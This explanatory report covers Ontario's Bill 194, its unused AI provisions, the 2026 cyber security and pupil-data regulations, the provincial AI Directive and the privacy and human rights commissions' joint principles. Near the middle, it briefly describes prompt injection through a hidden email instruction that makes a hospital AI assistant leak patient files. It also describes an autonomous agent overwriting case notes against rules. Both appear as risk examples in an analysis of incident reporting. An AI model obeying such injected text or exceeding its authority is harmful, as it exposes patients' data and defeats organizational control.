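# Ontario's Bill 194 after royal assent: putting its rules on public-sector AI into effect

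## What the Act says about AI and when it came into force

Bill 194 is an Ontario law on cyber security, artificial intelligence (AI) and privacy in the public sector. It received royal assent, the formal approval that turns a bill into a statute, on 25 November 2024. The enacted text, the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024), puts nearly all of its substance in two schedules. Schedule 1 creates a standalone statute, the Government of Ontario's *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, 2024* (2024), usually shortened to EDSTA and called "the Act" from here on. Schedule 2 amends the Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (FIPPA), which governs access to records and handling of personal information at provincial institutions.

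All the provisions on AI are in sections 5 to 8 of Schedule 1, and they bind nobody until the government makes regulations under them. Schedule 2 does not mention AI, but it has had more legal effect on AI projects so far because its duties bind institutions directly.

### Statutes, regulations and directives

A statute needs a vote of the elected Legislative Assembly. A regulation is also law, but cabinet or a single minister makes it without a vote of the Assembly, using a power granted by a statute. Most of the powers in the Act belong to the "Lieutenant Governor in Council", which in practice means cabinet. Formally, the term refers to the Crown's representative in the province acting on the advice of the Executive Council. The Act reserves technical standards for the minister of public and business service delivery and procurement, who can make regulations on them without cabinet.

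A directive under the Act is an instruction from the minister to public bodies. The bodies that receive it must comply, so it binds them much as a regulation would, but it is easier to make because the ordinary rules on filing and publishing regulations, in Part III of the Legislation Act, 2006, do not apply to it. The minister can address a directive to all public bodies or to one class of them. The Management Board of Cabinet, a committee of ministers that oversees how the government runs itself, also issues directives, but these do not depend on the Act.

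The minister can issue directives on only part of what the Act covers. Section 4 allows directives on cyber security to any public sector entity, and section 11 allows directives to school boards and children's aid societies on digital technology for people under 18. The AI sections contain no such power. If the minister wanted to stop hospitals from using a particular AI tool because of how it makes decisions, the Act would provide no quick way to do so; cabinet would have to make a regulation. A section 11 directive could presumably still cover an AI tutor that a school board gives to pupils, since that is digital technology for under-18s, and a cyber security directive could deal with the security of an AI system.

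### Which systems and which bodies

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment, and the system's objectives may be explicit or implicit. This definition is broad enough to cover a chatbot, a fraud-scoring model and a program that ranks job applicants. The word "infers" presumably excludes software that only follows fixed instructions, but the Act does not define the word, and there will be borderline cases. Cabinet can add other systems to the definition by regulation.

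A "public sector entity" is any of the following:

- an institution under FIPPA, other than the Legislative Assembly;
- an institution under the Municipal Freedom of Information and Protection of Privacy Act (MFIPPA), the municipal counterpart of FIPPA;
- a children's aid society;
- a school board.

Besides ministries, the FIPPA group includes hospitals, colleges and universities, as the law firm Hicks Morley notes in *Ontario Modernizes Its Freedom of Information and Privacy Regime* (2026). The MFIPPA group includes municipalities, police services boards and public libraries. Private companies are outside the definition, so a firm that sells an AI system to a city has no obligations under the Act.

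The firm's involvement does not exempt the city, however. The Act treats a public body as using an AI system whether the body built it, bought it, had a third party develop it, or used a publicly available one. A clerk who drafts letters with a free online chatbot is using an AI system in the same sense as a ministry with a custom model.

### Sections 5 to 8, duty by duty

Section 5 contains the main duties. It applies only to public sector entities that cabinet has prescribed, meaning specified in a regulation, and only if they use or intend to use an AI system in circumstances that cabinet has also prescribed. Section 6, on disclosure and human oversight, has its own list of bodies and circumstances, which need not match those in section 5. Under section 8, by contrast, the minister both picks the bodies and writes the standards.

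| Provision | Duty | What a regulation must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| 5(2) | Give the public information about the use of the AI system | Bodies and circumstances; the rules on what to publish, when and how |
| 5(3) | Develop and implement an accountability framework | Bodies and circumstances; the framework's form and content |
| 5(4) | Manage the risks of the system | Bodies and circumstances; the steps to take |
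| 5(5) | Follow requirements on how to use the system | Bodies and circumstances; the requirements |
| 5(6) | Refrain from prohibited uses | Bodies and circumstances; the prohibition |
| 6(2)(a) | Disclose information about the use | Bodies and circumstances under section 6; the content of the disclosure |
| 6(2)(b) | Have an individual oversee the use and provide additional information | Bodies and circumstances under section 6; the rules for oversight and information |
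| 8 | Conform to technical standards | The minister's choice of bodies and the standards themselves |

If cabinet prescribed only the bodies and circumstances, the duties would not all have the same effect. Risk management under section 5(4) consists of "such steps as may be prescribed", so there would be nothing to do if the regulation set out no steps. The accountability framework is arguably different. A prescribed body must develop one "in accordance with the regulations", and a court could read that as a duty to have some framework even where the regulations leave its contents open. That reading is untested, and a sensible drafter would avoid raising the question.

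Section 7 lists what cabinet may put into the regulations. An accountability framework could assign roles to specified individuals and require documentation for different phases of a system's use, including its performance and monitoring. Risk management could include reporting and record-keeping. Cabinet could confine a system to specified purposes or forbid its use. It could also exempt bodies from publishing information in specified circumstances. Because the list follows the word "including", cabinet's general power to govern AI use may extend beyond the items on it.

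Human oversight appears only in section 6. The same individual must oversee the use of the system and provide additional information about it, which a regulation could extend to telling people how to make inquiries. The Act does not specify how much authority this person must have, so a regulation would determine whether they read every output or can overturn one. A regulation under section 5 could require a risk assessment before launch, because that section can apply as soon as a body intends to use a system. Section 6 applies only when a body is using one.

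If a college uses a chatbot to screen applications for admission, the chatbot is an AI system because it infers from what applicants have written and generates recommendations. The college is a public sector entity because it is a FIPPA institution, and it is using the system even if an outside vendor built it. But the college would have no duties under section 5 for its chatbot if cabinet prescribed colleges only for AI in hiring, or prescribed admissions decisions only at universities. Section 5 applies only once a regulation covers both this college and this kind of use, and no regulation has done so. Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026) reports that the first two regulations under the Act, which the government filed in March 2026, left AI out.

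### The limits in sections 12 to 15

If cabinet eventually prescribed colleges and admissions, and the college ignored its duties, the Act would give a rejected applicant little help. Under section 12, nothing in the Act establishes a private law duty of care, which is the first thing a claimant has to prove in a negligence suit. The applicant therefore could not base a negligence suit on the college's failure to publish information or supervise the chatbot. Section 12 does not remove a duty of care that arises from another source.

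Under section 13, failure to comply with the Act, or with a regulation or directive under it, does not affect the validity of any decision, policy or instrument. The rejection would therefore stand even if the college had used the chatbot in a way that a regulation prohibited. The applicant could still challenge it on grounds outside the Act, such as discrimination under the Human Rights Code.

Sections 1 to 16 also do not create an offence, a fine, an inspector or a right to complain. Section 2 provides for reports of cyber security incidents to the minister or a specified individual, but the corresponding wording for AI is only "reporting and record-keeping", with no recipient named. A regulation might name one. As it stands, the statute gives no one the job of checking how public bodies use AI.

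The other two limits determine which rules prevail in a conflict. Under section 14, other statutes and regulations prevail over the Act and anything made under it. Section 15 puts directives of the Management Board of Cabinet above directives under the Act. Because the minister cannot issue directives on AI, section 15 matters mostly for cyber security and children's technology. It does not put Management Board directives above regulations, so it would not give them priority over a future AI regulation.

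### When each part took effect

After royal assent, Cabinet still had to name a day for the Act to come into force. It did so on 28 January 2025 in the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). Sections 1 to 16, which are the whole Act except the clauses on commencement and title, took effect the next day.

The same order set two start dates for the FIPPA amendments. Those that began on 29 January 2025 were mostly preparatory or administrative. For example, they let cabinet make regulations about privacy assessments and protected whistleblowers who report contraventions to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC), the independent officer who oversees access and privacy law. The heavier duties began on 1 July 2025, which gave institutions about five months to prepare. One small amendment, on customer service information, had already taken effect on royal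 assent.

One schedule has therefore given cabinet the power to regulate AI in the public sector since 29 January 2025, while the other has imposed duties on provincial institutions since 1 July 2025. Those duties cover personal information, which many AI systems use.

### The privacy duties of July 2025

Under Schedule 2 of Bill 194, the first duty of an institution's head is to ensure that a written privacy impact assessment is prepared before the institution collects personal information. The assessment must explain why the institution needs the information and its legal authority to collect, use and disclose it. It must also record the sources of the information, the job titles of those who will have access, the retention period, the safeguards, and the steps the institution will take to prevent a breach and reduce the harm from one. The institution must take those steps before collecting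 the information or, if that is not possible, within a reasonable time afterwards. The IPC can ask to see any assessment.

If the chatbot collects information from applicants, the college needs an assessment first, even if no AI regulation exists. The requirement is less clear for a college that already collects applications and only replaces its human readers with a chatbot. FIPPA requires an institution to update its assessment before a significant change in the *purpose* for which it uses or discloses the information. The purpose is still to choose students, so on a narrow reading the switch to AI might not require an update. In practice, institutions may be more careful. In *Changes to Privacy Impact Assessments*, the Ontario college Humber asks staff to contact its legal and privacy office whenever they plan to buy or use new software that collects or processes personal information.

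The second duty concerns breaches. An institution must report to the IPC any theft, loss or unauthorized use or disclosure of personal information if it is reasonable to believe there is a real risk of significant harm to an individual. Unless another law forbids it, the institution must also notify the people affected. Significant harm includes identity theft, financial loss, humiliation and damage to relationships. An employee who pastes a client's file into a public chatbot without authority may well have caused a reportable breach, depending on how sensitive the file is and how likely it is to be misused.

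The IPC oversees these duties. After a complaint, or on other reasonable grounds, it can review an institution's information practices and order the institution to stop or change a practice, or to destroy personal information collected through it. The AI sections contain no comparable power. But these rules protect only privacy. Assessments are not required to address whether a system is accurate or treats groups of people fairly, and the rules do not cover AI systems that handle no personal information.

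Hicks Morley points out that Bill 194's privacy amendments did not extend to institutions under MFIPPA, such as municipalities, school boards, police services boards and public library boards. In late 2025, for example, a college had to write an assessment before collecting personal information for a new AI tool, but a school board had no matching duty under MFIPPA.

### What changed in 2026

The legislature has since passed Bill 97 to close that gap. The Government of Ontario's *Plan to Protect Ontario Act (Budget Measures), 2026* (2026), as the bill is titled, received royal assent on 24 April 2026. It adds almost the same provisions to MFIPPA, covering privacy impact assessments, safeguards, breach reporting and IPC reviews with binding orders. They take effect on 1 January 2027, so municipal institutions are still preparing as of early December 2026. The IPC updated its guide to privacy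 impact assessments for these institutions on 13 August 2026, according to Di Felice (2026).

Bill 97 did not change the Act's AI sections, and the province's consolidated text of June 2026 showed no amendments to any part of the Act. Other changes in the bill make it harder to find out what public bodies are doing. Since 1 July 2026, institutions have had 45 business days to answer a request for records, up from 30 calendar days, according to *Bill 97 Explained* by the law firm WeirFoulds. The bill also excluded certain records prepared or collected under the Act from both freedom of information statutes. Most of these concern cyber security, but one category covers records naming the third-party software that school boards have acquired and authorized to access a student's personal information. Where that software is an AI product, a parent can no longer obtain those records through a freedom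 of information request.

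## The first regulations, whom they cover, and the missing rules on AI

Cabinet made the first two regulations under the Act on 12 March 2026, just over a year after the Act came into force. Earlier that year, the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement (the Ministry), which administers the Act, had consulted on draft rules about cyber security and pupils' data. The government filed the regulations on 23 March, and they took effect on 1 July. Neither mentions AI, though both affect some AI systems.

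The Ontario Public School Boards' Association, which represents the English public boards, responded to the consultation on 9 February. OPSBA (2026) supported the new duties but asked who would pay for them. The previous year's funding had included only a small one-time amount for basic security tools, and 23 boards were sharing a security operations centre under a one-year pilot. Many boards had no chief information officer or IT manager. The association wanted funding for the main and alternate cyber security contacts that each board would need. The final rules kept that requirement but provide no money. The response does not mention AI.

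### Cyber security: O. Reg. 51/26

The Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 51/26* (2026) prescribes these bodies:

- educational institutions as FIPPA defines them, which means colleges and universities;
- public hospitals in Groups A, B and C, a classification under the Public Hospitals Act;
- the University of Ottawa Heart Institute;
- children's aid societies;
- school boards.

The Act lets Cabinet cover ministries, provincial agencies, municipalities, police services boards, public libraries and hospitals in other groups, but the regulation leaves them all out. The Ministry describes the rules as being for the broader public sector, meaning publicly funded bodies outside the ministries, so it is unsurprising that ministries are not covered. Leaving out municipalities is harder to justify on grounds of risk. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *Written Submission on Bill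 194* (2024) lists municipalities, universities, schools and hospitals as sectors at particularly high risk of cybercrime, and the regulation covers all of these except municipalities.

Each prescribed body must have a cyber security program that includes at least the following:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Designate a senior manager with authority over cyber security as the main contact, and another as alternate | In force since 1 July 2026; the body must report changed details within 10 business days |
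| Complete a cyber security maturity assessment | By 1 July 2027, again within two years of completing the first, and at least once in every two-year period after that |
| Send the Ministry a summary of the assessment | Within 30 business days of completing it |
| Report a critical cyber security incident to the Ministry | As soon as reasonably practical, and no later than 72 hours after confirming it |

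A maturity assessment measures how well developed a body's security practices are. The Ministry's Chief Information Security Officer endorses the standards or best practices that bodies must follow when doing one, and receives the summaries and incident reports. Each summary must name the framework used, give an overall score and list areas for improvement. The regulation sets no minimum score and no deadline for fixing weaknesses, so a hospital could probably score badly every two years and still comply.

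Bodies that completed an assessment in the year before 1 July 2026 can count it as their first. The regulation then treats it as completed on 1 July 2026, so the next one is due by 1 July 2028, according to the law firm BLG's *Ontario introduces cyber and educational technology regulations*. The time limit for the summary also runs from 1 July 2026. On a literal reading, a college that decided in October 2026 to rely on an earlier assessment would already have missed the mid-August deadline for its summary.

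The Ministry's *Implementation Guidance for Cyber Security Regulations* (Government of Ontario, 2026) is dated 16 April, about eleven weeks before the duties began. It is meant to help bodies meet the requirements, and little suggests that the province intends to enforce them. BLG expects the province to use the reports to fund security and possibly to coordinate across institutions, rather than for enforcement. That fits the Act, which provides for no fines or inspectors.

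### When an AI failure becomes a reportable incident

Whether a prescribed body has to report a failure of an AI system depends on the definition of a critical incident, which has two parts. The incident must have affected the security, continuity, confidentiality, integrity or availability of the body's digital information, or the infrastructure that holds or transmits it. It must also meet at least one of these criteria:

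- it significantly harms the delivery of public services;
- it poses a risk to public safety;
- it leads to significant recovery work or activates the body's incident response plan;
- it poses a significant risk to the body's reputation and public confidence in it.

This definition does not require an attacker, so on a plain reading, an AI system that fails on its own can cause a reportable incident if the failure affects information or infrastructure.

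*Ontario’s AI Law is an ‘empty shell’, privacy watchdog warns* (Urosevic, 2026) covers a conference where Christopher Parsons, the IPC's director of research and technology, described three AI risks. One is prompt injection. An outsider could hide an instruction in an email that makes a hospital's AI assistant disclose patient files. This would breach confidentiality, and the hospital would have to report it if, for example, it activated its response plan. Parsons also warned about AI agents with too much autonomy, which might change data against an organization's rules. If an agent at a children's aid society overwrote hundreds of case notes, the society would have to report that too, because the integrity of the notes would suffer and recovering them would take significant work.

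If a university's biased admissions chatbot marked down applicants from certain schools, the harm could be serious and the press coverage terrible, but the university's data and servers would be intact. The incident would not meet the first part of the definition, so the university would not have to report it. The same would usually be true of a chatbot that gives students wrong advice.

Some cases are harder to classify. If an AI note-taker enters the wrong drug in a patient's chart, the record is false although nobody has tampered with it. It is unclear whether this affects the record's "integrity" because neither the Act nor the regulation defines that word. Timing could also be a problem, since the 72 hours run from when the hospital confirms the incident, and an AI system can make errors for months before anyone notices.

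The reports go to the Ministry, and the regulation does not require anyone to send a copy to the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario (IPC). The IPC had asked for copies of reports on significant incidents that might involve personal information, in case a body underestimated the privacy risk. A body must still report to the IPC separately where privacy law requires it.

### Pupils' data: O. Reg. 52/26

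The second regulation, the Government of Ontario's *O. Reg. 52/26* (2026), applies to all school boards, and only to them. A board must give written notice when a pupil's digital personal information will go to the outside owner or operator of a software application. This requirement covers software that the board uses to carry out its duties under the Education Act and software that it acquires for pupils to use.

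The notice must state:

- the specific pieces of information concerned;
- the legal authority for disclosing them;
- the purpose of the disclosure;
- the name of the application and of its owner or operator;
- the contact details of someone at the board who can answer questions;
- the rights of people who think the information has been handled improperly.

For a pupil under 16, the notice goes to a parent or guardian and must explain the parent's rights as well as the child's. Pupils aged 16 or 17 receive the notice themselves, and the regulation does not require the board to tell their parents. Boards must send notices as early in the school year as operationally feasible. If a pupil leaves during the year, the family (or the pupil, if 16 or older) can ask for notice of what the board has disclosed that year.

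This duty to inform gives families no right to refuse. Section 9 of the Act would have let cabinet prohibit some uses of children's data or make boards report on them to the minister, but cabinet did neither. However, Bill 97 removed records naming such software from the freedom of information system, so the notice may now be the main way families can find out which companies receive a child's data. They might want to know because of incidents like the PowerSchool one of late 2024 and early 2025, in which outsiders accessed pupils' records at many Ontario boards.

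The regulation can apply to AI products because its definition of a software application includes any free or paid digital product or service that runs on an operating system. An AI tutor is covered if a school board acquires it for pupils and the supplier receives their names or work. A program that predicts which pupils are likely to drop out is also covered if the board uses it for its duties under the Education Act and an outside company operates it. If the board ran the same program on its own servers and no outside company received the data, it would not have to give notice.

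Even where the regulation applies, the notice does not have to state that the product uses AI, explain how it reaches its results or say whether it is accurate. If the supplier will train its models on pupils' work, the board should arguably mention this as a purpose of the disclosure, but the regulation does not expressly require it. It is also unclear whether a board has "otherwise acquired" a free chatbot that a teacher introduces without asking it.

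Boards need to know what software they have before they can send accurate notices. BLG advised them to complete an inventory of all their software, and of the personal information each supplier receives, by September 2026. The inventory would also show a board many of the AI products in its schools, although the regulation does not require the board to label them as AI.

Children's aid societies have no matching duty, so a society that gives a supplier's AI tool access to a child's file does not have to notify the family under this regulation, though other privacy law still applies. The societies hold sensitive records about children, and the Act allowed cabinet to include them, as Hicks Morley points out. Cabinet did prescribe them for cyber security.

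### No regulation on AI so far

A hospital that cabinet has prescribed for cyber security does not also fall under the Act's AI duties, because the Act has no general list of prescribed bodies. O. Reg. 51/26 prescribes the hospital "for the purpose of section 2 of the Act", which deals with cyber security, and O. Reg. 52/26 prescribes school boards for section 9. Sections 5 and 6, on AI, need their own lists of bodies and circumstances, and cabinet has not made any.

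In July 2026, the Ministry's page on the statute, *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, listed only the two regulations. In August, the Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario* said that the province would continue to consult as it considered "potential requirements for the broader public sector". A 9 September entry in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, an international database of AI policies, described what the Act might achieve "if regulations are approved".

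The province then released an AI Industrial Strategy on 30 November. The Canadian Shield Institute, an independent policy institute, found no legislative commitment to govern AI systems in its assessment of the strategy, *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy* (2026), though the strategy does mention future policy frameworks on responsible AI use. Those frameworks could include a regulation, but as of early December 2026 there is no public sign of an AI regulation or a formal proposal for one.

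The Ministry's page lists no minister's directives under the Act, but some may exist, since the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario pointed out in 2024 that the government does not have to publish them. A school board could in theory be following an unpublished directive on classroom technology. However, the minister cannot issue directives under the AI sections.

### The dispute over leaving the rules to regulation

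Critics predicted this gap while Bill 194 was still before the legislature. In its submission of 24 June 2024, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario called it understandable to leave much of the detail to regulation when a technology is changing quickly, but objected that the bill left the principles to regulation too. It wanted the statute itself to state that public-sector AI systems must be valid, reliable and safe, protect privacy, and affirm human rights. The bill's preamble mentioned privacy, but a preamble does not have the force of law.

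The IPC also wanted the statute to ban some uses of AI, and suggested a list like the one in the European Union's AI Act. That act prohibits, among other things, scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, and predicting crimes solely from a person's profile or personality. The IPC wanted the rules for other uses to become stricter as the risk increased. It objected to the government overseeing its own compliance, with no consequences for breaking the rules. It asked the legislature to confirm the IPC's oversight role and to require public consultation before any regulation. It warned that the federal government had already been criticized for leaving the substance of its proposed AI law to regulation and had changed course.

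The province's law reform agency made a similar case ten days before royal assent. In the Law Commission of Ontario's *Submission To Government of Ontario Bill 194 Consultations* (2024), it argued that without guidance in the statute there was "no assurance" that regulations would deal with human rights, fair procedures or ways to challenge a decision. It also feared that the public would be shut out of the most important choices. Its ten recommendations included:

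- applying section 5 to every public sector entity that uses AI, without waiting for cabinet to prescribe any;
- a public registry of AI systems;
- notice to people when AI makes or helps make a decision about them, including notice of their right to contest it;
- an impact assessment covering privacy, human rights and procedural fairness before a system goes into use;
- an independent AI Commissioner, who would review the law within two years.

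The legislature adopted none of these, and the Act also has no purpose clause or list of banned uses. Under the Law Commission's timetable, the review of the Act would have been due by late November 2026.

Putting more of the rules in the statute would not have removed the need for regulations. The Law Commission's draft left the risk categories to regulation. Its impact assessments were part of an accountability framework that the province would have had to develop first, with obligations that varied by risk category, so they could also be on hold today. Other proposals depended less on cabinet. The duty to notify people about AI decisions was not tied to the risk categories, so it could arguably have applied without them, and the IPC's proposed bans would have applied from the day the Act came into force. Cabinet has not used its power under section 5(6) to ban anything, and the Auditor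 General's 2026 audit found that the government had named no prohibited uses.

The case for the government's approach is that a law with general powers lasts longer than one with detailed rules. According to the OECD's AI Policy Navigator, developing the Act showed the value of a durable law that lets the government refine requirements "as risks and technologies evolve". The entry recommends phasing in requirements and aligning them with existing privacy and cyber security rules. When the Government of Ontario announced the bill in May 2024, in *Ontario Strengthening Cyber Security and Protecting People Online*, it promised to consult the IPC, the OHRC (the Ontario Human Rights Commission, which promotes rights under the Human Rights Code) and AI experts as it developed regulations.

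The cyber security regulation offers some support for this argument. It followed a public consultation and arrived about 14 months after the Act came into force. Guidance came afterwards, and bodies have a year to complete their first assessment. The consultation also partly addresses the Law Commission's fear that the public would have no say, although the Act does not guarantee that the government will consult next time.

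But the same regulation weakens the claim that AI changes too quickly for rules. Cyber threats also change quickly, and cabinet responded by requiring regular assessments under standards that an official can update. It could do the same for AI risk assessments. A phased approach would also be more convincing if the government had published a date for the AI phase. More than 22 months after sections 5 to 8 came into force, it has not, and the critics' warning that AI rules were not assured has proved correct so far.

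The IPC kept asking for changes after the Act took effect. In its June 2025 annual report, as described in Lexpert's *Ontario privacy commissioner asks province to fill legislative gaps*, it called for enforceable regulations with safeguards on public sector AI and for independent oversight of its use. It also asked for stronger cyber security, better protection of children's data and an update to MFIPPA. The province has since at least partly met each of the last three requests through the two regulations and Bill 97, but it has not made the binding AI rules or created the independent oversight.

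Urosevic reported on 13 April 2026 that Parsons had described the Act as "no more than an empty shell". That was too sweeping, because the government had filed the two regulations three weeks earlier, but it was accurate for AI and still is. Parsons also called the Act a laudable and timely effort, and advised that, until regulations appeared, public bodies should follow the principles the IPC and the OHRC had published that January. Existing privacy law also gives the IPC some influence over AI. The IPC had already applied its views on AI safeguards in a decision about biometric exam monitoring at McMaster University.

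The Law Commission of Ontario saw the greatest danger in policing and the courts. It argued in 2024 that Bill 194 excluded AI in criminal justice, so police could adopt facial recognition surveillance or predictive policing (using data to forecast crime) without guardrails. This seems to understate the Act's reach over police. Police services boards are institutions under MFIPPA, so cabinet could prescribe them and the circumstances in which section 5 would apply. The Commission wanted the Act to name police services and apply to them automatically. Courts are a clearer omission because the Act's definition of a public sector entity does not include them, and bringing them in would probably require an amendment.

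## The AI Directive and the joint principles of the privacy and human rights commissions

Until regulations are made under the Act's AI sections, public bodies in Ontario have two documents to guide them. The AI Directive is an internal government rule that binds ministries and provincial agencies. The joint principles from the IPC and the OHRC address the whole public sector but are not binding.

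### The AI Directive of December 2024

Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on 1 December 2024, six days after Bill 194 received royal assent. The Management Board of Cabinet issued it under the Management Board of Cabinet Act, so it would stay in force even if cabinet never made an AI regulation.

The Directive covers all ministries and provincial agencies, but not hospitals, universities, school boards or municipalities. Its definition of an AI system is almost the same as the Act's. Its duties apply to "use cases", meaning purposeful applications of AI to a policy, program or service, whether the government built the tool, bought it or found it online. A civil servant asking a chatbot to tidy up one email is arguably not a use case.

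The Directive has six principles:

- AI benefits the people of Ontario;
- its use is justified and proportionate, and the systems are reliable and valid;
- its use is safe, secure and privacy protective;
- its use affirms human rights and does not discriminate;
- its use is transparent, and people can get meaningful explanations of decisions;
- its use is accountable and responsible.

These are there to inform decisions. The firmer duties come in a separate section on requirements, which begins with risk management. A ministry that wants to use AI must:

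1. document the problem it wants to solve and determine whether AI is justified;
2. identify the risks;
3. assess them and determine the risk level;
4. apply controls in proportion to that level;
5. monitor the system and keep the assessment up to date.

If a ministry wanted a chatbot to answer questions about student loans, it would first have to write down what was wrong with the existing service and consider whether a chatbot was a sensible way to fix it. The Directive leaves further direction to operational policies and guidance, and does not itself define the risk levels or list the controls.

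Ministries must report their AI use cases and the associated risks to the Ministry every year, and work with it to publish a list of use cases. If the public deals directly with the AI, or if AI is involved in a decision that directly affects someone, they must also disclose the use publicly and give people an accessible way to ask about it. The Directive expressly creates no new way to have a decision reviewed. Someone refused a benefit after an AI system scored the application could find out that AI was involved, but could challenge the refusal only through whatever appeal already existed.

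Human oversight appears only in the sixth principle, which calls for it to be clear and ongoing. The requirements do not oblige anyone to review a system's outputs or give anyone the power to overturn them, although a ministry could choose human review as one of its controls. The published list, the Government of Ontario's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) use cases in the Ontario Public Service*, has a field for the "human in the loop" but none for the risk level or the controls. For one internal chatbot, the OPS Generative AI Assistant, the government filled in that field by noting that a human enters the prompt and interprets the output. This is true of nearly every chatbot, so the entry reveals little about oversight.

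Provincial agencies have similar duties. They set up their own approval processes, keep risk records, publish their own lists and report to the ministry responsible for them.

All compliance checks under the Directive are internal to the government. The Ministry collects the reports and sends an annual report to the Management Board, which can exempt a ministry or agency in exceptional circumstances. The government's Chief Information Security Officer can stop an activity that poses an imminent and significant security risk. The Directive gives the IPC and the OHRC no role and sets no penalties. The Auditor General has since examined how well ministries follow it.

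The version of the Directive online in April 2026 contained no amendments, and the province still listed the Directive as current in August. Officials must review it at least every two years, so the first review is due by about 1 December 2026, but they do not have to publish the result.

### From the 2023 statement to the joint principles

In their *Joint statement by the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario* (2023), dated 25 May 2023, the IPC and the OHRC urged the province to establish "a binding set of robust and granular rules" for AI in the public sector. They also promised to work together on guiding principles. The Directive later set binding rules, but only for ministries and agencies.

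On 21 January 2026, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Their news release, *Privacy and Human Rights Commissions release joint principles for responsible use* (2026), presents the principles as building on the 2023 statement. Patricia Kosseim, the privacy commissioner, told Global News that it was urgent to remind institutions of their existing obligations (*Ontario watchdogs release strategy for ‘responsible’ use of artificial intelligence*). She hoped that regulations would follow "sooner rather than later" and set binding rules for all public institutions.

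Shortly before publication, Kosseim and the OHRC's chief commissioner, Patricia DeGuire, wrote to the Secretary of Cabinet, who heads the Ontario Public Service. Their letter, *IPC-OHRC Principles and the OPS AI Directive*, compares the new principles with those in the Directive and clarifies some of the wording.

### What the six principles ask for

The joint principles use the Act's definition of an AI system and apply from its design to its retirement. All six have equal importance.

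To be **valid and reliable**, an AI system must meet "independent testing standards", and objective evidence must show that it does the job the institution wants it for. The wording leaves unclear whether an outsider has to run the tests. According to the letter, institutions must independently verify performance in real operating conditions and not rely on a vendor's assurances. On that reading, a hospital could probably test a system itself, but it would have to do so before launch and regularly afterwards, and check that the system works for different communities.

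Under the principle that AI should be safe, the commissions want institutions to watch for harm to people's lives, health and economic security, and to the environment. Institutions should assess a system again for each new use. If a system becomes unsafe, the institution should turn it off, temporarily or permanently, and review the harm it did. Under the accountability principle, the institution should name a person responsible for pausing or retiring the system. An institution that may have to switch off a system at short notice also needs another way to do the work.

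**Privacy protective.** Institutions need clear legal authority to use personal information, and should use no more than the purpose requires. They should tell people when an AI system uses their information and, where appropriate, let them correct it, including anything the system generated about them.

The principles' request on automated decisions is probably the most expensive to meet. Under the principles, people should be able to opt out of a high-risk automated process that could materially affect their well-being and have a human decide instead. For processes that are not high-risk, they should have at least a right of review. A university that let applicants opt out of AI screening would have to keep enough staff to read those applications. The principles do not define "high-risk", but they refer institutions to the impact assessment tools on the two commissions' websites.

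**Human rights affirming.** Institutions should look for and correct discrimination in a system and its data. They should also avoid the "uniform use of AI systems with diverse groups". For example, a telephone service that understands some accents badly treats every caller the same way but serves some of them worse. Governments must also respect the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, so they must not use AI to unduly target protesters or excessively monitor marginalized communities.

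**Transparent.** Institutions must notify people when they are interacting with an AI system or reading something it generated. They should publish a plain-language account of how the system works and keep technical records, such as details of the model and its training data. They must also be able to describe how and why a system produced its outputs. Institutions may be unable to do this with a large language model, since even its developers can only partly explain individual outputs.

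**Accountable.** Before using a system, an institution should assess its effects on privacy and human rights and complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured set of questions about how an automated system could affect people. Humans should be able to intervene in real time. Groups affected by a design decision should have a chance to challenge it.

Staff should be able to tell an independent oversight body, without fear of reprisal, when a system breaks legal, technical or policy requirements. FIPPA already protects people who report contraventions of that statute to the IPC, but an employee's report that a system is inaccurate may have nothing to do with privacy law.

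Finally, institutions should be subject to review by an independent body that can enforce the principles and order corrections. No body in Ontario has that power over AI as such. The IPC can make orders about privacy, and the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario, which is separate from the OHRC, decides discrimination claims. A hospital cannot create its own regulator, so the legislature would have to act on this request.

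### The letter's comparison with the Directive

| AI Directive | Joint principles | What the joint principles add, according to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits the people of Ontario | No separate principle | Nothing; the public interest is the basis of all six |
| Justified, proportionate, reliable and valid | Valid and reliable | Independent checks in real conditions; attention to data quality and diverse communities |
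| Safe, secure and privacy protective | Safe; privacy protective | Protection from harms beyond misuse of data; monitoring and retirement of systems; privacy by design |
| Human rights affirming and non-discriminatory | Human rights affirming | Practical steps against bias; limits on surveillance |
| Transparent, with meaningful explanations | Transparent | Public explanations of how systems work; records of models, data and monitoring |
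| Accountable and responsible | Accountable | Impact assessments, whistleblower protection and independent review |

Only the Directive's first principle, on public benefit, has no counterpart in the joint principles. The IPC and the OHRC support the principle's aim, and they credit the Directive with addressing whether an institution should use AI at all, as well as how.

The letter presents the two documents as complementary and is meant to avoid "adding burden to users". That seems optimistic, because the Directive alone does not require a ministry to offer anyone a human decision-maker, and offering one would cost money. The letter also compares only the principles, so it leaves out the Directive's most concrete duties, such as annual reporting and the published list of use cases. It also omits a difference that favours the Directive, which is that the joint principles have no direct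 equivalent to the rule that AI use must be proportionate to the problem.

### How much weight the principles carry

Di Sauro and Kulinich (2026) of the law firm DLA Piper describe the principles as non-binding in *IPC and OHRC lay down new principles for responsible use of AI*, and the IPC and the OHRC only "strongly encourage" institutions to adopt them. But the commissions also state that the principles "will ground our assessment" of how organizations adopt AI. The law firm Lerners concludes in *AI Governance Reimagined* that regulators will evaluate an institution against the principles if its AI tools come under scrutiny.

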